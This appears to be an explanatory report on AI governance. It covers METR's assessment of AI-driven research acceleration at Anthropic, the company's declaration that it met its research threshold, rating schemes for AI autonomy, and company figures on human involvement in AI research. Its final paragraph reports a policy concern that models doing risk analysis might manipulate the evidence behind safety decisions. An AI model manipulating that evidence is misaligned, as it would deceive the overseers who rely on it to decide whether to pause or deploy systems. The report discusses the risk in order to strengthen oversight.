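METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examined whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises its main estimate that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

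Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't contribute to the assessment, thought Anthropic had already met it. On 10 November Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations of future models, not on observations of current ones.

The policy allows this because it covers acceleration that Anthropic observes or expects. This wording is useful because a company that waited for certainty might add safeguards too late, but it also makes the decision hard for outsiders to check. METR's range included increases well below a doubling.

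The statement is some evidence that companies will not always interpret thresholds in ways that avoid extra duties. But it may also have benefited Anthropic somewhat, because the company was about to sell shares and investors could see rapid AI-driven progress as a sign of a technical lead.

If a significantly redacted risk report covers a model that meets the threshold, outside reviewers must assess the report and see nearly all of the redacted material. Meeting the threshold doesn't automatically stop development. Anthropic promises to delay development if it is clearly ahead of its competitors and can't make a strong case that catastrophic risks are contained. If competitors are close behind, it promises a delay only when all of them have strong safety measures and its own fall short of theirs.

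### Rating capability and autonomy separately

*Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) proposes separate scales for capability and autonomy. The capability scale rates how well a system performs compared with skilled adults and how wide a range of tasks it can do. A "competent" system matches at least the median skilled adult, and an "expert" one matches the top 10%. The autonomy scale runs from a tool that a person fully controls to an agent that acts by itself.

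Greater capability makes more autonomy possible but does not require it, as with ExxonMobil's separate levels for ability and permission. A medical model could outperform almost every doctor and still give advice only when a doctor asks for it.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use four ratings:

- autonomy, or how far the system acts without outside direction
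- efficacy, or how much it can affect its environment
- goal complexity, or how complicated the aims it can pursue are
- generality, or how wide a range of tasks it can handle

An efficacy rating captures some of what capability tests omit, because it is lower for a system that can only observe a simulation than for one that can change things in the physical world. The calculator agent would rate high for autonomy and low for everything else, while a coding agent that waits for approval might rate low for autonomy and high for almost everything else. Adding an approval prompt would lower only the autonomy rating, as it would with Cihon and colleagues' separate scores.

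Four ratings are harder to write into a rule than one. A regulator would have to decide whether an agent with high autonomy and low efficacy needs more safeguards than one with low autonomy and high efficacy, and companies would argue about where to set the threshold. The autonomy rating also doesn't measure whether the approver catches problems, so the regulator would still need evidence like the results of Anthropic's experiment with paid testers.

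### How much AI research still involves people

Companies have begun to publish figures on human involvement in their research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised this work. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

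Google DeepMind instead counts the code changes that still need a human to steer or contribute. About 88% did, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), although AI wrote most of the company's production code. Google reported no significant acceleration in its overall progress.

OpenAI measures whether agents finish the jobs researchers give them. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They did well at checking training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running models.

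These figures can't rank the companies by autonomy. Claude could lead a project while people approve each important step, and a Google engineer could "contribute" to a change by fixing one line. People might still review the 12% of Google's changes that needed no engineer's contribution. Each measure is more useful for following one company over time, if its method stays the same. Claude's rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is a large change in people's role that a benchmark score wouldn't show.

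According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people still make the company's most consequential decisions, including setting research priorities, judging results and deciding whether to "scale, pause, or deploy" its systems. But AI may increasingly produce the evidence for those decisions. In its policy, Anthropic anticipates that models at its research threshold might do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment, and recommends that developers then consider whether the models have manipulated the evidence.
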